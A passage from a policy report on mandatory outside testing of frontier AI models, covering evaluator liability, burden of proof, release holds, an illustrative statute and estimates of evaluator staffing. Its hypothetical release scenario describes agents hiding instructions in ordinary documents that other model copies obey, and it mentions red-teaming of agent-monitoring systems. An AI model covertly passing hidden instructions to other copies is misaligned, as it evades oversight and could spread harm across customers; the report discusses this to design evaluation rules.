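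Bessent's objection is strong against rewarding developers for passing a test. Legal protection is worth most to the developers most likely to cause an accident, and a pass is the result evaluators are least able to guarantee. Letting a court consider an audit alongside other evidence, as California's SB 813 does, gives developers some reason to volunteer for audits without excusing them from liability.

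Evaluators have a better claim to protection, because one lawsuit after a catastrophe could bankrupt a small nonprofit. The FRONTIER Act would make licensed verifiers immune from such lawsuits, except over deaths or serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct. It relies on the threat of losing their licences to keep them careful. The government must revoke a verifier's licence if a model it verified turns out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer didn't carry out.

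This gives verifiers a strong reason to report problems, but also to recommend every fix they can think of, which would make the important ones harder to find. A careful verifier could also lose its licence over a capability that nobody could have detected with the methods of the time. It would be fairer to judge verifiers on whether they used sound methods and reported the limits of those methods.

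### Who should rule

Evaluators should supply evidence, and a public body should decide what happens to the model, because part of that decision is a value judgement. Under the FRONTIER Act, for instance, risk reduction is acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A biologist can estimate how much a model would help someone make a weapon, but has no special authority to weigh that against faster drug discovery. The law can require an official to give reasons for this judgement, and a court can review them.

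Evaluators can also be honest more easily when someone else makes the decision. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies, as CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports. The pressure would be much worse if auditors could stop a launch by refusing to sign off. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, a post on LessWrong, gives the example of Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron while also selling it consulting services.

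If the law doesn't define "safe enough", the private body that writes the audit report has to decide what it means, even if the law calls that body an assessor. Fathom criticises OpenAI's proposal because the government would set only the audit method, whereas under the Great American AI Act and Anthropic's proposal it would set the required safety outcomes. The FRONTIER Act defines "safe enough" broadly and lets verifiers propose their own benchmarks, subject to government approval. Since developers would choose their verifier, they could look for one with easy benchmarks.

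Public bodies can also be slow, short of experts or under political pressure. The US government has already withheld test results for reasons that people familiar with the matter called political. Representative Josh Gottheimer still wants mandatory government review of the most advanced models, and has said that third-party audits alone are not enough. The practical compromise is to give evaluators the right to warn the regulator directly, set the regulator a deadline, and make it publish its reasons.

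### Boeing and the 737 MAX

An opinion article in Fortune (2026) argues for licensed verifiers by noting that if Boeing found a structural problem in testing, it wouldn't decide alone whether the plane was ready to fly. This is formally true, because the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new airliner before it carries passengers. But the FAA authorises Boeing employees to do much of the certification work on its behalf, and Boeing still pays them.

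Boeing's 737 MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the plane's nose down without any action by the pilots. It relied on one sensor at a time. Faulty readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

The House transportation committee reported in September 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly in a simulator in 2012, and had called the result catastrophic. Federal guidance assumed a response within four seconds. Four of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about the pilot's slow response, and the committee found no evidence that they had told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey of employees with this authority, 39% of those who replied reported undue pressure. An AI evaluator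 who reports only through the developer would be in a similar position, so the regulator should receive the evaluator's report at the same time as the developer, as the FRONTIER Act requires.

Boeing also made MCAS much more powerful late in the plane's development, and key FAA engineers later told the Transportation Department's inspector general that they hadn't known about the change. An AI developer could likewise train a model further after evaluators test it, so permission to release should cover only the version they tested.

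A public body may delay even when it has the evidence and the power to act, as the FAA did after the first Boeing 737 MAX crash. In December 2018, the agency's own analysis estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The FAA let the planes fly while Boeing worked on a fix, and grounded them only after the second crash. A statute can make such delays less likely by listing results that require a hold unless the regulator explains in writing why it is allowing the release.

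In December 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve the individual employees who act for it and introduced penalties for managers who interfere with them. AI evaluators are in a better position because they don't work for the developer. But an AI regulator would lack the FAA's detailed engineering standards and decades of accident data, and the FAA struggled to supervise delegated work even with these. The regulator would need staff who can repeat an evaluator's tests and challenge its report.

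### When the result is inconclusive

Even a careful test may not show whether a model is above or below a legal limit. In that case, what happens next depends on who has the burden of proof.

When an evaluation is inconclusive, whether the model can be released depends on who has the burden of proof. If the state has to prove that the model is dangerous, the release goes ahead, so the developer benefits from giving evaluators too little time or access to reach a conclusion. If the developer has to prove that the model is safe, the release stops, and a slow or incompetent evaluator can keep a harmless model off the market.

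Recent proposals put the burden of proof on different parties. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce would have to justify an emergency order, according to Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). California's November plan would make companies prove that they comply with the state's standards. If they can't, a court could bar them from developing more models until they do, according to Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast and favours strong rules. Requiring a developer to prove compliance is easier to justify than requiring it to prove safety, because the developer has records of what it did but may not know everything its model can do.

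For a test before release, the burden of proof could shift partway through. The state would first have to show that the model has a dangerous capability. Once an evaluator had demonstrated one, the developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient. If the result was inconclusive because the developer had withheld something, the review period would pause until the developer handed it over. If the evaluator had run out of time, it would get one extension.

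#### How long a hold may last

The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed rules on this. The Secretary can issue a provisional order after making a preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent. The provisional order lasts at most 45 days. A final order requires a written finding, lasts 90 days, and can be renewed only on a new finding based on current facts.

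A developer can ask for an expedited hearing and then appeal to the federal courts in Washington, D.C. It can also apply to have the order lifted, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days. Orders cover modified versions of the model and, by default, later models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer can't avoid an order by renaming a near-copy. The maximum penalty is $10 million per violation per day, or up to $900 million for a single violation that lasts 90 days.

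These powers are for emergencies. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", and an inconclusive test would rarely show that. California's proposed shutdown power also requires compelling evidence of an imminent threat, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. A legislature that wants to hold a model while evaluators finish their work needs a separate, milder power with a shorter time limit.

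### Objections to a mandate

Delay is the most serious practical objection. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the opinion newsletter Amuse on X, compares the FRONTIER Act's verifiers to bridge inspectors. It argues that if only three firms qualify and each appointment takes nine months, the shortage has the same effect as a ban. It also asks how long a new company's money would last after a refusal.

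Fees are a smaller problem for the companies the bill covers. At Brundage and colleagues' upper estimate of $600,000 for a basic audit, ten audits would cost 0.06% of the $10 billion that a company must have spent to fall under the verifier requirement, while waiting could cost far more. The law should therefore set deadlines for evaluators and the regulator as well as for developers, and let a release go ahead if no evaluator is available and nobody has shown that the model is dangerous. That last rule would allow the release of some untested models, but without it a company's ability to compete would depend on whether it could find an evaluator.

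Companies may also do the minimum. A developer could prepare only for the listed tests, and its evaluator could run only those tests. Unannounced checks would help. The FRONTIER Act would let the government order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce a verifier's findings. This could work like the back-checks in Gujarat if officials ordered these assessments at random and not only after an incident.

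The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a poorly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". For instance, a passing result might falsely reassure the public. A paper Bogen co-wrote for the organisation warns about capture, where an industry gains control of its overseers, and about "regulatory moats", rules that protect established companies from new competitors. Broadband Breakfast reports that the paper also says industry proposals mostly concern catastrophic risk and may miss harms to civil rights.

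A statute can deal with false reassurance by setting an expiry date for every result, attaching no legal benefit to it, and banning developers from advertising a pass as government approval. The civil rights criticism is harder to answer within the same law. Whether an AI hiring tool discriminates depends partly on how an employer uses it, so testing the underlying model before release would miss much of the problem, and uses like hiring need their own assessments.

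Developers might move away from a strict state or country. Wiblin thinks they couldn't leave California quickly, because a company can't relocate all its researchers in a few months and the state's laws can, within limits, cover companies that only do business there. His argument is weaker over several years, and also for a small country, where a developer could launch late or not at all. Small countries would do better to adopt a shared test and accept each other's results.

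Companies may also challenge the law in court. Wiblin expects them to claim that California is restricting free speech, regulating beyond its borders, or denying them due process when it orders a shutdown. Legislators can reduce these risks by regulating access to a model rather than what anyone may publish about it, limiting the law to models used or offered in the state, and giving companies written reasons for a shutdown order and a quick appeal. Federal law could still override a state's rules. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new catastrophic-risk auditing duties on developers.

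#### The case for voluntary checks

The White House prefers voluntary checks. Its June 2026 order creates no mandatory licence or clearance before release, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*. The September accord relies on pledges.

Voluntary arrangements can start quickly and change easily. Anthropic had METR staff inside the company about a month after Amodei's pledge, while the Illinois audits don't begin until 2028. But a company that expects a bad result can refuse the test or end the arrangement. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* objects that the companies racing to ship products also decide whether those products are safe. The government has also gone beyond cooperation, using export controls in June to force two Anthropic models off the market. A statute would at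 least tell developers in advance which results could lead to a hold and how to appeal.

### An illustrative requirement

The eight clauses below are the author's own construction and don't come from any bill. All days are working days.

1. **Duty.** A frontier developer must have each new model tested by two outside evaluators before wide internal use, before release, and after any major change. "Release" includes previews for selected customers.
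2. **Evaluators.** The developer chooses one evaluator and the regulator assigns the other. A levy on developers pays both.
3. **Testing.** Evaluators get the exact version for 20 days, with all reasonably necessary access. They spend at least a quarter of the time looking for capabilities that aren't on the regulator's list. Any delay by the developer extends the period.
4. **Alarm.** If an evaluator demonstrates a capability that could contribute to a catastrophe, listed or not, it tells the regulator and the developer within 1 day. The developer responds in writing within 5 days, and testing continues for 10 extra days.
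5. **Report.** Evaluators report their evidence and its limits to both within 3 days of finishing. They don't certify the model.
6. **Decision.** If nobody has demonstrated such a capability, the developer may proceed 5 days after the reports, unless the regulator orders one extension of up to 10 days. Otherwise the developer must show that its safeguards are sufficient, and the regulator decides within 10 days.
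7. **Hold and appeal.** A hold must be the least restrictive measure that deals with the risk. It lasts up to 30 days, and the regulator can renew it only on new written findings. An independent tribunal decides appeals within 10 days, including appeals about late decisions, and the hold stays in force meanwhile.
8. **Limits.** Permission expires after six months or at the next major change. It gives the developer no protection in a lawsuit.

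### One release with two possible results

Suppose a developer wants to release a model that can chat and also run as an agent in customers' offices. The regulator's list covers hacking, biological weapons and automated AI research. The evaluators tested the model before wide internal use, and they receive the release version on day 1.

| Day | The test finds nothing | The test finds an unlisted capability |
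|---|---|---|
| 9 | Open-ended search turns up nothing unusual | An evaluator notices that two agents with no link between them are finishing each other's work |
| 12 | Listed tests continue | The evaluator finds that agents hide instructions in ordinary documents and that other copies obey them, in 14 of 40 attempts |
| 13 | Listed tests continue | The evaluator alerts the regulator and the developer |
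| 18 | Listed tests continue | The developer proposes a filter that removes hidden instructions |
| 20 | Testing ends | Testing continues with the filter on |
| 23 | Both evaluators report, and note that they didn't test large groups of agents | Testing continues |
| 28 | The developer releases the full model | Testing continues |
| 30 | – | Testing ends; with the filter, the behaviour appears in 1 of 40 attempts |
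| 33 | – | The evaluators disagree about whether the filter is sufficient |
| 43 | – | The regulator allows the chat version and holds the agent version for up to 30 days |
| 45 | – | The developer appeals |
| 55 | – | The tribunal upholds the hold |
| 65 | – | An improved filter stops the behaviour in all 300 new attempts, and the regulator lifts the hold |

The regulator has to decide on day 43, although its two evaluators disagree. One thinks that one success in 40 is tolerable if the developer monitors its agents. The other points out that with thousands of agents, one hidden instruction could spread between companies. Clause 6 requires the developer to settle this doubt, and it hasn't. Clause 7 prevents the regulator from blocking the chat version, because the demonstrated risk comes from agents that read and write shared documents.

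The discovery delays the chat version by 15 working days and the agent version by 37. After 300 clean attempts, the behaviour is unlikely to still occur in 1% of attempts or more, but it could still occur less often.

In the version where the test finds nothing, the model could still have the same hidden capability, because the evaluators might have looked at agents one at a time and never compared their work. The developer would legally release the model on day 28. If customers later found agents obeying hidden instructions, clause 8 would let them sue, and the regulator would need an emergency power like the one in the FRONTIER Act to suspend the model.

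## How many evaluators a mandate would need

The eight illustrative clauses would require two evaluators to work on every new model for 20 working days at a time, more than once per model. Before setting a date for this duty to take effect, a legislature needs a rough idea of how many people the work would take and how many people can do it.

### The evaluators who exist now

METR had about 20 staff in spring 2025, according to its job advertisement *Senior Software Engineer*. In late November 2026 its website listed 25 technical and 7 operations staff, in addition to its leaders and policy staff. Not all of this growth adds to the total number of evaluators in the field. Ryan Greenblatt, now on METR's technical staff, was chief scientist at Redwood Research, another evaluator, when he helped investigate the Hugging Face breach.

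METR's funding has grown faster than its staff. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) reports that a philanthropic initiative raised about $38 million for a joint project with the research organisation RAND, of which about $17 million was for METR. CNBC reports that METR's contributions in 2024 totalled $13.6 million. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. Commitments can cover several years, so that total isn't directly comparable with annual income. It is still a lot more than METR had said it could use. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) estimated that each of its three main lines of work could make excellent use of about $5 million in 2026, or $15 million in total.

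METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said that the organisation is short of talent rather than money, according to Business Standard. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that for the field as a whole "the problem, as always, is money", because evaluators need a viable way to earn a living. Both could be right, because METR has rich donors and a new evaluator may not. An evaluator without such donors has to find customers, and the most obvious ones are the companies it would test.

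Commercial evaluators can grow quickly. Vals AI went from eight employees to roughly 30 during 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August. But Vals builds benchmarks for professional work, and someone who can judge a model's legal drafting can't necessarily judge its advice on growing a virus.

Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest $1 billion over five years, the largest sum on offer. Anthropic says the investment is for building capacity in independent evaluation, while Accenture says it is for "AI safety", which could include much besides evaluators. If Accenture spent its whole share on evaluators, at an assumed $500,000 a year each for pay and overheads, it could employ 400 of them for the five years. Neither company has published how many staff the money would fund. Accenture has about 799,000 employees, but probably very few of them have tested a frontier model.

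Government institutes started with very different budgets. The British government set aside £100 million in 2023 for the taskforce that became AISI, which had more than 30 technical staff by May 2024. The US Congress allowed up to $10 million for the American institute in the 2024 financial year. The European Union has a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, according to TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). Its members are advisers rather than full-time testers.

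Adding these organisations' capacity together would count some of it twice, because some of the capacity that governments appear to have is the same few people at METR. AISI is one of METR's funders, and the EU's AI Office pays METR for technical help in assessing loss of control.

### An estimate of the demand

Suppose a law covers eight developers, each of which makes four major releases a year. Evaluators test every release once in four risk areas, such as hacking and biology, with four people working for 20 days on each area. The number of full-time staff needed is:

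Staff = (developers × releases × areas × people × days) ÷ working days in a year

With these inputs, the work comes to 8 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 20 = 10,240 person-days. At 220 working days a year, that is about 47 full-time staff. Requiring two evaluators for each area doubles this to 93. Six embedded evaluators at each developer, the number METR has at Anthropic, would add 48, for a total of 141.

These figures are estimates based on assumed inputs. METR's recent work gives some idea of whether they are reasonable. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own agents, and two people spent three weeks on OpenAI's. Those projects took about 15 and 30 person-days, compared with 80 for one risk area in the estimate. But each project examined a single kind of safeguard, while a risk area can include several abilities as well as the safeguards against them.

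The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others at their starting values.

| Input | Starting value | Range | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 8 | 5 to 12 | 29 to 70 |
| Releases per developer each year | 4 | 2 to 8 | 23 to 93 |
| Tests of each release | 1 | 1 to 3 | 47 to 140 |
| Evaluators per area | 1 | 1 or 2 | 47 or 93 |
| Risk areas | 4 | 3 to 6 | 35 to 70 |
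| People per area | 4 | 1 to 6 | 12 to 70 |
| Days per area | 20 | 4 to 55 | 9 to 128 |
| Days a year each person spends testing | 220 | 110 to 220 | 93 to 47 |

The formula multiplies its inputs, so doubling any of the first seven doubles the answer. The inputs with the widest plausible ranges therefore matter most. Test length has the widest range, since SecureBio had four days with Astra while METR spent 11 weeks on Anthropic's research data. The number of tests per release has a narrower range but gives the highest figure in the table, 140 staff. Legislators can set both in the statute. Lowering the revenue threshold to cover a few more developers has a comparatively modest effect.

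The number of releases is also easy to underestimate. In 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview, Fable, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. If a law counted each as a major release, an estimate of four a year would be too low for Anthropic alone.

Under the illustrative clauses, if each model has one major change, two evaluators each have to test it three times. This is six times the workload in the starting estimate and requires 279 staff. Adding the embedded evaluators brings the total to 327, about 13 times METR's current technical staff. METR's list of updates for the whole of 2026 has summaries of only two pre-release evaluations, of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, alongside its reviews and red-teaming projects.

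A staff of 47 wouldn't be enough if releases came close together. Each release needs 16 people for 20 days. With 32 releases a year, an average of about three would be in testing at once, which 48 people could handle. But if release dates were random, four or more releases would overlap about a third of the time. Developers also watch each other's launches, so releases may bunch together more than they would at random. A regulator would have to employ more people than the average workload requires, or let some developers wait.

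### Why the headcount is too low

Evaluators specialise, but the estimate treats them as interchangeable. An even split of the 47 people would put about 12 in each risk area, and a shortage of biologists can delay a release even when hacking experts are free. Each team also needs someone experienced enough to notice when a result looks wrong. The Frontier Model Forum says that repeating a developer's test takes knowledge of AI systems, statistics and the risk being tested. When it surveyed the field in August 2025, it found that few organisations could do such assessments well.

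Developers want to hire the same people as evaluators do. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's $445,000 Job Seeks 'Tasteful And Strategic' Talent to Solve AI Problems* describes a safety research post at OpenAI that pays $295,000 to $445,000. METR's job advertisement *Member of Technical Staff* offers $285,548 to $503,116. METR can evidently match a developer's salary, but as a nonprofit it can't offer shares in a company that might soon be worth far more. Governments have a harder time matching these salaries. The ordinary US federal pay scale stops just under $200,000, although agencies can make exceptions for some specialists.

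Government institutes also need staff with security clearances for tests that use classified information about weapons. Vetting often takes months, and in the United States applicants normally have to be citizens, which rules out many AI researchers.

Evaluators spend a lot of their time on work other than testing. They have to build harder tests as models outgrow the old ones, and AISI took five months to build one of these, Zero Energy. If half of each person's year goes on building tests, training and writing reports, the starting estimate rises from 47 to 93. The METR advertisement lists its capabilities research, which measures how well models do on dangerous tasks, as "currently paused". METR published a harder set of long tasks in November 2026, so it hasn't abandoned this research, but it may be too small to keep all its work going at once.

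Computing is expensive too. The investigation of the Hugging Face breach used about $400,000 of credits. If each of the 128 area tests in the starting estimate cost that much, the annual bill would be $51 million, more than double the cost of employing 47 people at $500,000 each. Most tests should cost less, because the investigators used their credits largely to have AI agents read huge numbers of transcripts. A long hacking test with hundreds of attempts could cost more. Relying on free credits also makes evaluators dependent on the developer. In their study of evaluation infrastructure, Adan and colleagues count a philanthropic grant as a resource the evaluator controls, but credits from a provider as only partly under its control, because the provider can withdraw them.

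AI agents could let each evaluator do more, as they did in that investigation, but people still have to check the agents' work. TNW reports that Greenblatt called the result a "slop-vestigation" because the investigators relied heavily on AI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, objected that the field was using flawed tools to make up for "completely inadequate human time". A legislature shouldn't assume that AI will solve the staffing problem by the time its law takes effect.

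The investigation itself took six days rather than the planned two. Incidents are hard to plan for, and the estimate leaves them out. California's attorney general alleges 80 incidents at OpenAI. If three people spent 20 days on each, the total would be 4,800 person-days, or a year's work for about 22 people. Those people would probably have to come from the teams that test new models.

### Europe's shortage of medical-device certifiers

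In 2017 the European Union adopted stricter rules for medical devices, partly because of a scandal over breast implants that a French company had filled with industrial silicone. Most devices that carry more than a low risk need a certificate from a "notified body", an organisation that a national authority has approved to check them. The new rules required every notified body to apply for approval again, under tougher conditions, and to examine devices in more depth. The law therefore increased the work while reducing the number of organisations allowed to do it.

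The first notified body got its approval in January 2019, about 20 months after the regulation entered into force. The EU delayed the main start date by a year, to May 2021, because of the pandemic. Manufacturers could keep selling many older devices under their old certificates until May 2024 at the latest.

By January 2023 this deadline clearly wouldn't work. The European Commission counted 36 approved bodies when it proposed a delay. Manufacturers held almost 23,000 certificates under the old rules in 2022, and about 17,000 would expire in the first five months of 2024. By October 2022, manufacturers had filed 8,120 applications under the new rules and received 1,990 certificates. The Commission feared that hospitals would run out of devices. It also blamed manufacturers, many of which hadn't prepared in time.

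In March 2023 the EU moved the deadline to the end of 2027 for higher-risk devices and the end of 2028 for the rest. Manufacturers got the extra time only if they applied for a new certificate by May 2024 and signed an agreement with a notified body by September 2024.

The problem was even bigger for diagnostic tests. About 8% of them needed a notified body under the old rules, and the new rules raised this to about 80%. In October 2021, only six bodies had approval to certify them. The EU extended those deadlines in 2022 and again in 2024, and the last one is now the end of 2029.

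AI evaluation has the advantage of being smaller in scale than medical device certification. A few hundred more evaluators would meet even the demanding version of the estimate, while Europe had thousands of devices waiting. But a device certificate can last five years, so a backlog shrinks once the notified bodies catch up. Frontier developers replace their models within months, so evaluators would soon have to repeat all their work.

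Extensions are also riskier for AI. Most of the devices that stayed on sale had passed an earlier check and had been in use for years. If a legislature suspends an AI testing requirement because evaluators are scarce, developers will release new models that no outsider has tested. Legislatures would do better to start with a duty that the existing evaluators can meet. If they do grant extensions, they should copy the European condition and give a developer extra time only if it applied early and has booked an evaluator.

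### Who should do which work

The Frontier Model Forum divides outside assessments into three kinds by purpose. Some confirm a developer's own tests by repeating them or checking the reasoning. Others test the developer's claims with methods the evaluator chooses. The third kind provides expertise or staff that the developer lacks. A statute shouldn't count this third kind as independent evaluation, since the evaluator is in effect working as part of the developer's team.

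Commercial firms are best suited to confirming large numbers of results. They can hire and train people for repeatable work, such as running a fixed set of tests on every release or checking whether staff completed the required reviews. They can also do the compliance audits that Illinois requires from 2028, which the estimate doesn't include. Their interest in winning the next contract matters less here because someone else can check this work afterwards.

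Nonprofits should spend most of their time on questions nobody yet knows how to answer. METR and Apollo Research developed many of their methods while studying loss of control and deception, when there was no established market for that work. Running the same hacking test on 32 releases a year would waste the time of their few experienced researchers. Those researchers would be more useful doing open-ended searches, incident investigations and embedded work, where an unexpected result is most likely to need expert judgement.

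State institutes should do the work that depends on secret information or public authority. They can test for weapons risks with classified material, keep question sets secret, and repeat other evaluators' tests without warning. If an institute repeated a random fifth of the tests in the two-evaluator estimate, with the same effort per test, it would need about 19 people, which is a manageable team for a large country.

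Most countries won't be able to do all of this alone. Adan and colleagues studied three joint tests by an international network of ten state institutes and found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. They also identify an arrangement in which an institute runs tests designed by others, with the EU's AI Office as the example. A small country could reasonably specialise in this way, for instance by testing whether a model's safeguards work in its own language, and rely on larger institutes for the rest. But it would still need a few people who can run and change a test themselves, or it couldn't question a larger country's results.

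### Raising the supply

A law could begin with the releases and risks that matter most and expand as the number of evaluators grows. The estimate gives a rough size for each phase:

| Phase | What the law requires | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One evaluator tests two releases a year from each developer, in two risk areas | 12 |
| 2 | One evaluator tests all four releases in four areas | 47 |
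| 3 | A second evaluator tests each area, and each developer takes in six embedded evaluators | 141 |

The existing organisations could probably manage phase 1, as long as the law covered only areas in which they have expertise. Developers would have to put forward the releases with the largest gains in ability, and the regulator could substitute another release if it disagreed.

Getting from phase 2 to phase 3 means tripling the workforce. METR grew from about 20 people in 2025 to around 35 in 2026, and if the whole field could grow by 50% a year, tripling would take nearly three years. Each year, the regulator could count the qualified evaluators in each area and start the next phase once there are enough. The law would also need a final date, because otherwise developers that dislike testing would benefit from a lasting shortage. Developers should pay the full levy from the first phase,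 so that there is money to train evaluators before they are needed.

Trainees learn this job mainly by doing it with someone experienced. If each four-person team included one trainee, the phase 2 workload would provide full-time places for about 12 trainees a year. The other three members would work more slowly while they taught, so the regulator should allow for this in its deadlines. Universities could help teach general skills, such as statistics and experimental design, but few can give students access to an unreleased model.

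Shared tools would help sooner. Anyone can already use Inspect, AISI's software for running tests. A common harness, a secure workspace and a pool of computing credits would save each evaluator from having to provide its own, and would let small organisations meet security standards they couldn't otherwise afford. If shared tools cut each test from 20 days to 15, the starting estimate would fall from 47 staff to 35. But evaluators who share tools could also share their mistakes. ARC-AGI-3's standard harness, for example, discarded models' reasoning. Each evaluator should therefore still try at least one setup of its own.

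Secondments could bring in specialists for a few months at a time. A government laboratory could lend a virologist, or a security company could lend someone who has broken into real networks. They would return with skills their employers can use. Developers could lend engineers to build shared tools, but those engineers shouldn't test their employer's models or see a competitor's. Employers should also promise in writing to take people back whatever the evaluation finds, since few people will risk their job for a six-month placement.
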